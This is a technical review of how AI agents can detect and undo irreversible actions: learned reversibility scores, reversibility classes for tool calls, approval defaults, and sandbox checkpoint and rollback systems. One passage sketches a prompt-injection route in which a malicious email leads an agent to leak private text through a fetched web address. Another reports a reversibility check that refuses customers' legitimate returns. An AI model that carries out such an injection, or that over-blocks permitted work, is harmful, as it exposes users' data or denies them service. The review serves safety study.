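The training procedure takes two observations from the same recording, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network then predicts which came first. For an action that leads from *s* to *s*′, the score is the estimated probability that *s* appears after *s*′. A score near 0 means the agent almost never returned to *s*. The score is used either to subtract reward for moves that appear irreversible or to reject any action whose score is below a threshold and choose another.

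The true degree of reversibility, the probability of returning to *s* under the best policy, is provably at least half the score, if the score is exact. The score can also be lower than the true value. Suppose an agent always moves from *s* to *s*′, then returns with probability *p* and otherwise never does. Over many runs, *s* comes after *s*′ in a share *p*/(1 + *p*) of all pairs of visits. This share is the score, so an agent that always returns gets 0.5, and one that returns once in a hundred times gets about 0.01. A high score is therefore good evidence that a way back exists, but a low score may only mean that the agent seldom took it.

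In Cartpole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, the researchers raised the usual limit of 200 steps to 50,000. They trained the network on recordings of random moves, then used it to filter the moves of an agent that acted at random. With a suitable threshold, the filtered agent kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps. In Turf, a gridworld in which walking on the grass ruins it, the method reduced the damage to zero. It also improved a standard agent's learning on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

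Sokoban also shows where the method can fail. In one example from the paper, undoing a push against a wall takes at least 17 further moves. If just one sequence of 17 moves worked and the agent chose randomly among four directions, it would complete the sequence without a detour about once in 17 billion attempts. The recordings would contain almost no returns, and the network would score the push as irreversible.

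*Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the fixed time window hides long return paths and that the single threshold works badly when different parts of an environment need different levels of caution. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within *K* steps, and *K* can be changed without retraining. The estimate still depends on what the agent does, so a larger *K* doesn't help if the agent never attempts the recovery.

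### Learning an arrow of time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, assign a number *h*(*s*) to each state instead of comparing pairs. They call it a potential, and it should rise when something irreversible happens and stay level otherwise. A neural network learns it from recordings of an agent that acts at random, by maximising

E[*h*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *h*(*s*ₜ)] − λ E[(*h*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *h*(*s*ₜ))²]

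The first term rewards any increase in the potential *h* from one step to the next, and the second limits large changes in either direction. If the agent moves back and forth between two states equally often, the increases and decreases cancel, and the best solution gives both states the same potential. In a two-state case where a share *f* of the moves go forward, the best difference in potential is (2*f* − 1)/(2λ), which is zero when *f* = 0.5 and largest when *f* = 1. The score for a transition is the change in *h*, and a designer can subtract any increase from the agent's reward.

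In a 7 × 7 gridworld with vases, the potential stayed level while the agent walked around. Each time the agent broke a vase, the potential jumped by roughly the same amount, so the potential effectively counted broken vases. This is an advantage over relative reachability, whose penalty almost stops growing after ten breakages. In Sokoban, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall, and could fall again if the agent moved the box away from the wall.

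The signal disappears in environments where nothing wears down or runs out. Rahaman and colleagues trained the potential on a car rolling in a valley, with and without friction. With friction, the car tends to come to rest at the bottom, where the potential was highest. Without friction, the car keeps swinging, and the potential was about a tenth as large and carried no useful information. When they added a clock to the vase world, the potential partly followed the clock, so every step looked slightly irreversible, although most of the breakages remained visible. Software states contain many things that act like clocks, such as timestamps, version numbers and growing logs, so a developer would have to remove these from the input or risk a false signal.

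### Why order in time is only a proxy

Both methods that learn from order measure what usually happens, whereas reversibility concerns what someone could make happen. For example, a person can unarchive an email with one click but rarely wants to. If the records show 99 archivings for every email moved back, then *f* = 0.99, and the arrow-of-time score reaches 98% of the value for an action that nobody can undo. The precedence score would be close to 0 for the same reason.

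Mistaking an irreversible action for a reversible one is more dangerous than the opposite error. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi workshop, broken vases come before whole ones, so breakage would look reversible. They train on random behaviour because random actions are unlikely to repair anything. A company's logs lack this safeguard. If its database administrators restore deleted records every day, deletion will look reversible even for an agent that has no access to the backups. Two states can also have equal potentials because no path connects them in either direction, so a score of zero does not establish that an action is safe.

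Logs can also omit the effect that matters. If an agent shares a document publicly and withdraws it an hour later, the permission setting returns to its old value and the logs show a completed reversal, but they don't include any copies that strangers made in that hour.

### Tool-using agents

*Leave no Trace* uses a separate component to estimate, before an action runs, whether recovery is possible. The check is the most transferable part of this work. The training method transfers less well, because a simulated cheetah can fall off a cliff thousands of times, but no company will let an agent repeatedly delete its production database to collect examples. Ordinary logs contain few unrecoverable actions, and finding none is weak evidence that a tool's calls are always recoverable. If 300 calls to a tool all proved recoverable, the true rate of unrecoverable calls could still be as high as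 about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

The estimator also needs more than the tool's name. In controlled experiments with files, Git, SQLite databases and three browsers, Waghmare and Sufi found that recovery depended on what state someone had saved beforehand, what had changed since, and which recovery route was available. A model trained only on tool names and arguments would give two identical calls the same score, even if only one had a backup.

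Language models might supply some of this knowledge before any damage is done, but direct evidence is scarce. *POLAR* offers an indirect comparison. It tested its check, which uses hand-written inverse relations, against a language-model critic that reviews calls before they run. With the hand-written relations, average task reward was higher for all six agent models on airline tasks but lower for five of the six on retail tasks. Task reward does not directly measure prevented harm, so these results do not establish which method judges recoverability better.

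World models, which predict what an action will change, could also help estimate reversibility. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, recommends them for agents that operate graphical interfaces, because these agents usually act in the real environment and could simulate a dangerous click first. So far, the models mostly predict what the screen will show. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) predicts the next state of the interface and finds that agents benefit more from structural information, such as whether a menu has opened, than from accurate pixels. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports that the advantage is small once agents have tutorials. Its world model is prompted to predict which elements will appear, disappear or change. Neither paper's model is asked to predict whether a change can be undone, and a screen may show the same "Deleted"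 message whether the file went to a recycle bin or was erased.

A world model can learn to predict damage if its training data includes damage. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) trains such a model for agents that repair degraded photographs. The training data consists of images from before and after each tool call, with labels for harmful and severely harmful results, and the model predicts the consequences of a call before it runs. A separate verifier then keeps the result or rolls it back. Harmful examples are easy to collect in this field because a tool can ruin a copy of a photograph while the original stays intact. Developers could collect similar data wherever they can copy the whole environment, for instance by running a deletion on a cloned database and then attempting the recovery. They cannot do this for actions such as emailing a customer, because the environment then includes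 a person, whom they cannot copy.

Where copying is impossible, people have to provide the labels. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise irreversible states so that a robot can ask a person for help when it is stuck. If the agent can't recover from such a state until someone intervenes, a reviewer can label a 100-step run by checking about seven states, repeatedly halving the recording to find the damaging step. This works only if the reviewer can tell from each state whether recovery is still possible. For a database, that may depend on a backup that isn't in the recording.

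## Sorting tool calls into reversibility classes

Someone who knows a tool well can often judge, without watching an agent use it, whether its effects can be undone. Someone who runs an airline's booking system knows that cancelling a ticket costs a fee and that an emailed voucher can't be recalled. In three papers from 2026, people record this knowledge in advance by assigning each action or tool to a reversibility class, which software can look up before the agent makes a call. The lookup needs no model of the environment and no recordings of past damage. Its accuracy depends entirely on the labels, and the three papers' schemes would assign some common actions to different classes.

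### Three schemes

*Revisable by Design*, from April, sorts actions by how far they can be undone if the user changes the request while the agent is working. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo. Creating a file is reversible because the agent can delete it, and booking a ticket is compensable because the agent can cancel it for a fee. Settling a payment is irreversible, and if the payment conflicts with the new request, no planning method can fully satisfy that request. An action counts as compensable if some follow-up leads to a result that is acceptable under the new request, so its class depends partly on what the user now wants.

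*POLAR*, from October, is a program that looks for a way to undo a call before running it, and refuses the call if it finds none that is good enough. It relies on a person to sort the ways of undoing each tool's effects into five tiers, T1 to T5. In T1, a different tool exactly reverses the call. In T2, the agent can undo the call with the same tool if a stated condition holds, as when it changes the number of bags on a reservation. T3 covers compensation, which includes cancelling and rebooking a flight because the new booking gets a new reservation number. Calls in T4 use up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate, and calls in T5 have an effect outside the system.

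Waghmare and Sufi proposed the classes R0 to R4 in November, with a rule for each. The agent may make R0 calls freely, and R1 calls if it notifies someone afterwards. For R2 calls, it must ask first or stay within a budget that a person has already approved. It must ask before every R3 call, and must never make an R4 call on its own authority. A call belongs in R1 only if it meets their three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the power to write it back, and no outside observer. For example, an audit log of old permission settings provides the record, but not the power to restore them.

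| | *Revisable by Design* | *POLAR* | Waghmare and Sufi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Idempotent | No tier, because the check skips read-only tools | R0, no effect |
| Exact undo exists | Reversible | T1 or T2 | R1, restorable |
| Someone can make it good at a bounded cost | Compensable | T3 | R2, compensable |
| Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | No separate class | No separate tier | R3, hard to recover |
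| Nobody can restore it or make it good | Irreversible | T4 or T5 | R4, irreversible |
| Example: an email to an outsider | Compensable, by sending a correction | T5 | R4 |
| Use of the label | Decides how far to roll back when the request changes | Gives a score from 0 to 1 | Sets an approval rule |

The schemes differ most on email. *Revisable by Design* classifies an email by whether a follow-up message can correct it, while the other two treat delivery to an outsider as final. Either approach can be right, depending on the email. A second email can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked passport scan, and both are sent with the same tool. The stricter approach can also penalise caution. *POLAR* puts handing a customer over to a human agent in T5, alongside emailing a certificate, although a hand-over is often the safest thing an unsure agent can do.

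R3 has no counterpart in the other schemes. It covers calls whose recovery needs another person and, by category, changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state. Giving a colleague access to a folder is therefore R3, even though revoking it may take one click. Including these changes by category is a sensible precaution, because access can cause harm before anyone revokes it. But this is a judgement about severity, so a reader cannot tell from an R3 label alone whether recovery is difficult.

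### Harmless to repeat and harmless

The word "idempotent" in *Revisable by Design* needs a correction. The paper describes idempotent actions as those that do not modify the world state, but the formula it gives is

exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*)

Under this formula, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once, which is the standard meaning of the term. Every action that changes nothing, meaning exec(*a*) ≡ id, satisfies the formula, but so do many that change a great deal. Permanently deleting a file is idempotent because a second deletion has nothing left to delete. Setting a flag, the paper's own example of a reversible action, is also idempotent.

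The difference matters because idempotent is the safest of the four classes, and the paper's rollback method never tries to undo actions in it. A developer who applied the formula literally could put permanent deletion in this class. The paper's examples (reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page) show that the class is meant for read-only actions, so "read-only" would be a better name.

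Idempotence is still worth recording, because an agent that knows a call is idempotent can safely retry it after a timeout. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) argues that such properties do not reduce to one scale from reversible to irreversible. Adding 1 to a counter is easy to undo but unsafe to repeat, while deleting a file is safe to repeat but may be impossible to undo.

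The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, treats the two properties separately. A server, the program that offers the tools, can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool, none of which covers compensation. According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the hints indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool interacts with outside entities.

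### How POLAR scores a call

*POLAR* turns its tiers into numbers. The human author gives each recorded relation a weight *w*, between 0 and 1, for how confident they are in it. For compensation, the author also sets a loss, the part that the compensation does not recover. One step of a recovery then scores:

- *w* in T1
- *w* in T2 if the condition holds in the current state, and 0 otherwise
- *w*(1 − loss) in T3
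- 0 in T4 and T5

A recovery sequence scores as much as its weakest step, and *POLAR* refuses the call if the score is below 0.80.

Suppose an agent wants to change a flight. The author is fairly sure that the agent could change it back, so *w* = 0.9, and expects fees to take a quarter of the value, a loss of 0.25. The step scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.675, which is below the 0.80 threshold, so *POLAR* blocks the call. If the recovery also needed a second step that scored 1, the sequence would still score 0.675. With *w* = 0.9, a step can lose at most 11% of the value and still meet the threshold.

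The score alone doesn't show which of its two parts is low. A free and complete undo that the author is only 67.5% confident in also scores 0.675. That case calls for testing the undo once and raising the weight, whereas an expensive compensation calls for asking the customer about the fee. Equal scores in two domains also need not mean equal harm, because losses have no common unit. Depending on the tool, a loss can be a share of a fee, a number of audit trail entries or a delay in days.

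In use, the score behaved much like a set of classes. Across 979 recovery plans that passed the check, it took only four values: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. The compensable plans, about a third of the total, had the two lower values. With so few values, a small change to the threshold can have no effect or a very large one. In a separate logged run, all the retail decisions that had a recovery candidate passed at a threshold of 0.85, but only 49% passed at 0.90. For airline decisions, 37% passed at 0.80 and all passed at 0.50. Nobody has calibrated the losses or the threshold against real damage.

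### POLAR's effect on task reward

The paper's experiments used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated customer-service requests and earns a reward for completing them correctly. Six models attempted 150 runs each in three domains, with and without the check. The table gives the average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, without *POLAR* and then with it.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
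|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

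Reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations, and half of those gains came from the weaker models on airline tasks. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, which had the highest airline rewards without the check, did worse with it, and GPT-OSS-120B's reward on retail tasks fell by more than half. The only gain in retail disappeared when the researchers compared matching runs of the same tasks. All six models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the losses of the two stronger ones probably better indicate how the check would affect a current agent, although two models are little evidence.

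The retail losses may be due to the tools *POLAR* blocked most often there, which return or exchange delivered goods and cancel pending orders. *POLAR* classified these tools as having external side effects, so they scored 0 regardless of what the customer had asked for. Customers often have good reason to request irreversible actions, and a check that considers only reversibility cannot distinguish a legitimate return from a mistaken one.

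It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse produced the airline gains. The researchers reran the airline test with Qwen3-8B and allowed only T1 relations. The airline domain has none, so the check refused nearly every call that would have changed anything. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the two results are indistinguishable. A weak agent may score better when it can't change bookings.

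None of these figures measures prevented harm, as the paper acknowledges. The reward falls when a refusal stops a customer's legitimate exchange, but it may not change when a refusal stops a serious mistake, because the agent fails the task either way. Across all the tests, *POLAR* blocked 1,745 calls, 910 of them because it found no candidate inverse. Nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so we don't know how many would have caused harm.

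### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi provide the largest set of labels to examine. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 MCP servers:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read. Of the 203 that change something, more than half are in R4, and few are in the intermediate classes. The classifications are draft judgements that the researchers made with AI assistance, and the counts describe the registry, not how often real calls are irreversible.

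To check the labels, the researchers compared them with hints supplied by the tools' developers. They converted the hints into classes by rule. A read-only tool became R0, and any other tool that reaches outside entities became R4. Among the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. Of the 481 tools with usable hints, 118 (25%) got a different class from the one in the registry. The class from the hints was higher in 85 cases and lower in 33. For 61 tools, the agent would have to ask for approval under one label but not the other, because the researchers' software requires approval from R2 upwards.

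The two sources agreed on 75% of tools, but most of that agreement was on read-only tools. They agreed on 280 of the 303 tools that the registry puts in R0, but on only 83 (47%) of the 178 tools that change something. Calling all 178 irreversible would have matched the registry more often, in 98 cases. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2. The most worrying disagreement is over ten tools that are read-only according to the hints but irreversible according to the registry. The comparison can't show which classification is correct for these tools.

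Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so the 51% match rate does not represent the whole registry. The match rate would be about 74% if each class were weighted by how common it is.

Most of the mismatches are in the middle of the scale. For tools in R0 and R4, 58 of 68 ratings matched, compared with 17 of 80 for tools in R1, R2 and R3. Only one of the 31 tools in R1 kept its class. One reason is that the scheme doesn't count notifications that a change sends out incidentally, as when moving a shared calendar entry alerts everyone invited. A reviewer who counts those alerts as disclosure will choose a higher class. The disagreement is a serious weakness because the middle classes are what a five-way scheme adds to a plain division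 into reversible and irreversible.

The review did not test whether independent raters agree. Sufi co-wrote the registry, which AI had helped to draft, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system. Matching labels may therefore reflect shared assumptions or a reviewer's readiness to accept suggestions. Mismatches are also hard to interpret, because some came from errors in the AI's proposals. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge all this and report no agreement statistic. They planned a test with three raters but did not carry it out.

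A proper test would have several people label the same tools separately before discussing them, using the same evidence and the same definition of what counts as an effect. It would also correct for chance agreement. Two raters who assigned classes at random in the registry's proportions would agree on 44% of tools, mainly because R0 is so common. Cohen's kappa makes this correction and equals 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

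Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, came closer to such a test by asking the simpler question of whether a tool was destructive, meaning that some call to it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models from different companies independently labelled 366 tools and agreed on 89% of them, with a kappa of 0.70. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' labels and settled on joint answers. These matched the models' final labels for 51 of the 56 tools the people were sure about. In all five mismatches, the models had called an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. This suggests that language models err on the side of caution when they label tools, although five cases are too few to establish it.

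Agreement could well be lower with more classes. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and chose one of four responses for an agent, including acting, asking and refusing. Each pair of annotators agreed on only 63% to 69% of scenarios. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and works for more than two raters, was 0.44. These results show how much careful people can differ on a related question, but they don't predict agreement on R0 to R4, because whether an agent should ask depends on more than reversibility.

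### Why a tool's name is not enough

Some disagreement about labels arises because calls to the same tool can have very different effects. A file-editing tool may change nothing in preview mode but overwrite the file otherwise. A database tool may accept any command, from a simple lookup to the deletion of a table. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assign each call the class of the tool's broadest effect and lower it only when the arguments match a narrow, explicitly listed form. If an argument is missing or unexpected, the call keeps the higher class.

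Such rules are easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads, but it can call a function that writes, so the first word does not prove that the command is harmless. In the review of the registry, the AI system proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page, and missed an option that saves the results to a file. The software passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but the researchers had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right.

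The class also depends on where the tool runs and who is using it. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway offered an undo for volume deletions in its dashboard but not in its API, so a single label for "delete volume" would have been wrong for one of them. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower the class of a private file edit to R1 if the system saves the old version first. If the software cannot confirm the saved copy before the call runs, the call returns to its original class. A saved copy cannot lower the class of a payment, an access change or a disclosure, because restoring a file does not reverse any of these.

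Even a well-founded label can omit a condition. The registry puts Git commits in R1, but the researchers found in recovery experiments that the documented undo does not restore everything if the commit completes a merge.

A call's class can also depend on earlier calls in the same session. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool that searches a user's email, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. If the agent can also fetch web pages, a malicious message could trick it into sending private text to a stranger by including the text in a web address. Fetching the page permanently discloses the text, even though it looks like reading. Once the agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

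### The cost of assuming the worst

Any scheme needs a rule for unlabelled tools. Waghmare and Sufi put them in R4. *POLAR* refuses a call that would change something if there is no recorded way to reverse it. Under MCP's defaults, an application should assume that a tool without hints makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with outside entities. These defaults make sense for a single call, since an unnecessary question does less harm than a lost database.

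The questions add up, however, because so many tools have no label. Trofimov and Novikov collected the hints of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026, and 26% of the tools had none. That share rises to 47% without one publisher, which accounts for 45% of the tools and sets all four hints on every one. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a higher share, 59% of 2,766 tools, in a random sample of servers. A worst-case default would therefore apply to roughly half of the tools an agent might encounter.

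To estimate the effect on users, Yao and colleagues paired destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 61% of the pairs, the application's default settings let the call run without enforced human approval. That share would fall to 5% if every application asked for approval before running any tool without a hint marking it as safe. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools whose hints mislabel them as read-only or non-destructive, so a default for unlabelled tools would not catch them.

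The default would also make users answer many more unnecessary questions. For tools that an automatic filter had wrongly flagged as possibly destructive, the share of pairs in which the user would have to approve the tool would rise from 33% to 83%. The researchers counted only whether a person gets to decide, not whether that person reads the question. Someone who approves dozens of harmless calls a day may well approve a harmful one too, in which case the default would protect less than the 5% figure suggests.

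Labelling the read-only tools would remove much of this burden. They make up 62% of the registry compiled by Waghmare and Sufi, and hints and registry agree best on them. An organisation could start by confirming which of its tools only read, and leave the harder distinctions between R1, R2 and R3 until later. It would have to check the tools itself or trust whoever runs the server, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. For tools that do change something, Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents tend to regard approval questions as friction and instead run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a mistake can affect.

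## Checkpoints and rollback in a sandbox

A sandbox also gives the operator a general way to undo mistakes. The operator can save a copy of the sandbox's state (a checkpoint) and later restore it (a rollback). As long as the effects stay inside the sandbox, the operator doesn't need a separate way to reverse each tool call.

Few agent systems offer rollback, but three recent ones do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep state between tasks and finds a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that can return to an earlier state within milliseconds. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent go back to an earlier point in its own work. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes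 rollback-induced reflection (RIR), in which a reviewing model decides when to go back and how far.

### What the systems save, and when

| | DeltaBox | AgentRewind | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | The task's repository | Most files in the workspace folder | The task's local workspace |
| Running processes | Yes | No | Only in simulated worlds, by repeating earlier actions |
| The agent's context | Yes, if the agent runs inside the sandbox | Yes | Yes |
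| Databases and services elsewhere | No | No | No |
| Time of the checkpoint | After an action, while the agent waits for the model's reply | Before each model call | Before each action |
| Who starts a rollback | The program that runs the search | The agent | A reviewing model, sometimes at the agent's request |

AgentRewind saves a database along with the other files if it is a single file in the workspace. None of the three systems restores a database that runs on a server elsewhere.

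Copying a whole sandbox after every action would be slow. In recorded runs of a code-repairing agent, Dong and colleagues found that each step changed an average of 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the stored files, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. It freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top. When the agent edits an old file, the changed blocks go into the new layer and the frozen layer stays intact. For memory, DeltaBox makes a paused duplicate of the agent's process. It also writes a second copy to disk in the background, in case it later has to discard the duplicate.

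AgentRewind uses Git, the version-control program, to record the state of the files around every model call and tool call. It keeps these records in a separate repository outside the workspace.

A checkpoint must capture files and process memory at the same moment. If a rollback restores only the files, the running process still has contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. Restoring only the process leaves it working on files that have changed since its memory was saved. DeltaBox therefore saves both between actions, when no file is half-written.

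### How a restore runs and what the agent remembers

To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches to the older file layers and starts a new copy of the paused duplicate. The new process receives no commands until both the files and the process state are restored. It then continues from the instruction after the checkpoint, with no sign that a rollback took place.

That works for a search program that tries many solutions and records the failures itself. An agent that works alone would probably make the same mistake again, so AgentRewind lets it leave itself a note. The agent asks for a list of up to 80 earlier points, picks one and writes down what went wrong. The system restores the files, cuts the context back to that point and adds the notes from all abandoned attempts. It takes the results of the steps still in the context from a log instead of rerunning them.

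One of the test tasks shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a set of files that included six deliberately broken ones, which it had to leave unchanged. After repairing the library, it ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files:

- An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but their contents did not match the originals.
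- An agent that restarted from scratch got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and it failed in all 26 restarts.
- The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs and finished the task.

Notes can also mislead. "The report is already in the folder" may have been true in the abandoned attempt and become false after the restore. RIR separates the two kinds of information. If the agent is at step *t* and returns to step *r*, the change is

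(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *M*) → (*s*ᵣ, *h*ᵣ, *M*⁺)

Here *s* is the state of the environment and *h* is the agent's history. Rollback restores both to the checkpoint. *M* is a memory kept outside the checkpoint, and it is updated to *M*⁺ instead of being restored. The memory holds the goal, general facts about the environment, milestones that earlier attempts reached, and the reasons the latest attempt failed. The instructions for writing it forbid any claim about the present situation.

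The reviewing model checks the agent's progress every four to eight steps, or sooner if the agent requests it. If the review triggers a rollback, a selector narrows the search to the steps that probably caused the failure. The selector then tries to choose the latest checkpoint that avoids the obstacle, to preserve as much good work as possible.

### Success rates and overheads

Dong and colleagues found that a DeltaBox checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds, which causes no delay because the agent is waiting for the model anyway. A restore takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 if the system has to use the copy on disk. Two sandboxes that save a whole virtual machine, E2B and CubeSandbox, needed about a second for a checkpoint and about half a second for a restore. Restoring by copying the files and repeating the agent's earlier actions took 14 seconds.

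These differences matter when an agent rolls back often. The test runs averaged about 26 checkpoints and 28 restores each. Saving and restoring took 1–2% of the total time with DeltaBox, 41.5% with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. The test replayed recorded runs, so it did not measure whether faster rollback helps an agent finish more tasks.

Zhuang and colleagues measured the share of tasks agents completed on their own benchmark, MettleBench, and on an existing one, Terminal-Bench 2.0. MettleBench has 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 hidden checks in a fixed order. After each submission the agent learns only which check it failed first, and five failures in a row at the same check end the run. The table gives the results for both benchmarks.

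| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Continue, with a safety model reviewing each action | 34.1% | 36.2% | Not tested |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

AgentRewind scored highest in every column, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting was not statistically significant. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which the team did not design, the agent completed about four more of the 89 tasks with AgentRewind than by continuing. On MettleBench, the advantage was modest for tasks that an agent without rollback finished or abandoned after few steps, and larger for the others. When the researchers gave the agent another chance at 50 runs that had already failed, it completed 30% with AgentRewind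 and 8% without.

The most useful AgentRewind result for scoring is that restoring an agent's context without its files can be worse than no rollback at all. In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 87.8% with the full system to 43.9% when the system restored the context but not the files. With no rollback, the rate was 62.2%. The agent probably did worse with partial rollback because it no longer remembered making the changes it found on disk.

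Yu and colleagues tested RIR on household tasks, simulated science experiments and general research questions. The table gives the average success rate over the three benchmarks.

| Model | No recovery (ReAct) | Retry with written lessons (Reflexion) | Earlier rollback method (GA-Rollback) | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 39.2% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 69.4% |
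| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |

RIR had the best average with all three models, but the earlier rollback method did worse than no recovery with two of them. Rollback throws away good work along with bad, so it helps only if the system goes back at the right time and to the right place. On the science tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, the full method scored 79.7%, a version that kept the memory but never restored anything scored 75.6%, and one that always went back to the start scored 71.6%.

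RIR used rollback only about once per science task, but it needed about ten extra model calls per task to review progress and choose checkpoints. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how long AgentRewind takes to save or restore, so nobody can compare its overhead with that of the other two.

The success rates of AgentRewind and RIR are not comparable because the tasks and models differ. Both rates measure whether the agent finished its task, which it can do without undoing all the harm it caused along the way. AgentRewind also had the advantage of a program that reported to the agent, after each submission, what was still wrong. Ordinary work seldom provides such feedback.

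### The recovery boundary

The recovery boundary separates the effects that a given rollback undoes from those it leaves in place. It often falls inside what looks like a single unit, such as a workspace folder.

AgentRewind restores most files in the workspace, but it takes no snapshot of files that hold passwords and other secrets. If an agent overwrites one of these, a rollback does not restore the original. The snapshots also omit file permissions, apart from the one that marks a file as a program. If an agent makes a private file readable to everyone on the machine, a rollback does not reverse the change. If the workspace itself is a Git repository, a rollback restores the working files but does not undo the agent's changes to the repository's history. Only 2 of the 82 MettleBench tasks were set up this way, although many programmers work directly in a Git repository.

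DeltaBox saves the task's repository, but several attempts at the same task share the rest of the virtual machine. Rolling back does not undo an edit made elsewhere on that machine.

None of the three systems reverses anything outside the sandbox. Yu and colleagues give the example of an email the agent has already sent. Dong and colleagues say that reversing writes to a remote database requires a mechanism outside the sandbox, such as a transaction in the service itself or a compensating action. Ding and colleagues include rollback of internal records, half-finished workflows and external effects in their count of 27 works, and note that rollback of external effects is rarer still.

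### The output-commit problem

Engineers faced the same boundary when they designed computers to survive crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) divides recovery methods into those that rely only on checkpoints and those that also log events so that a process can replay them after a failure.

Restoring a process from a checkpoint does not recall messages that have left the system. Suppose a process sends a message, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the message. Its restored state has no record of the message, but the recipient has it. If the recipient is another process in the same system, the system can roll that process back too. But if the message told a cash machine to pay out banknotes, the customer already has the money.

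Before releasing any output, the system must make sure that it will never have to roll back to a point before that output. This is the output-commit problem. *Analysis of Recent Checkpointing Techniques for Mobile Computing Systems* (2011) compares how different designs handle it. Output commit is not possible if each process saves checkpoints independently. If the processes coordinate their checkpoints, they must also coordinate before releasing output. With some kinds of logging, a process can release output without coordinating with the others.

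The solutions for crashes only partly help with agents. A system recovering from a crash has to return to the state that sent the message, so saving that state before sending the message is enough. When an agent makes a mistake, the operator wants to abandon that state because the message was wrong. Someone would have to check that the message was correct before releasing it, which is much harder than saving the state.

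A restored agent may also repeat an external act, such as a payment, if its restored context has no record of it.

### When a perfect restore destroys later work

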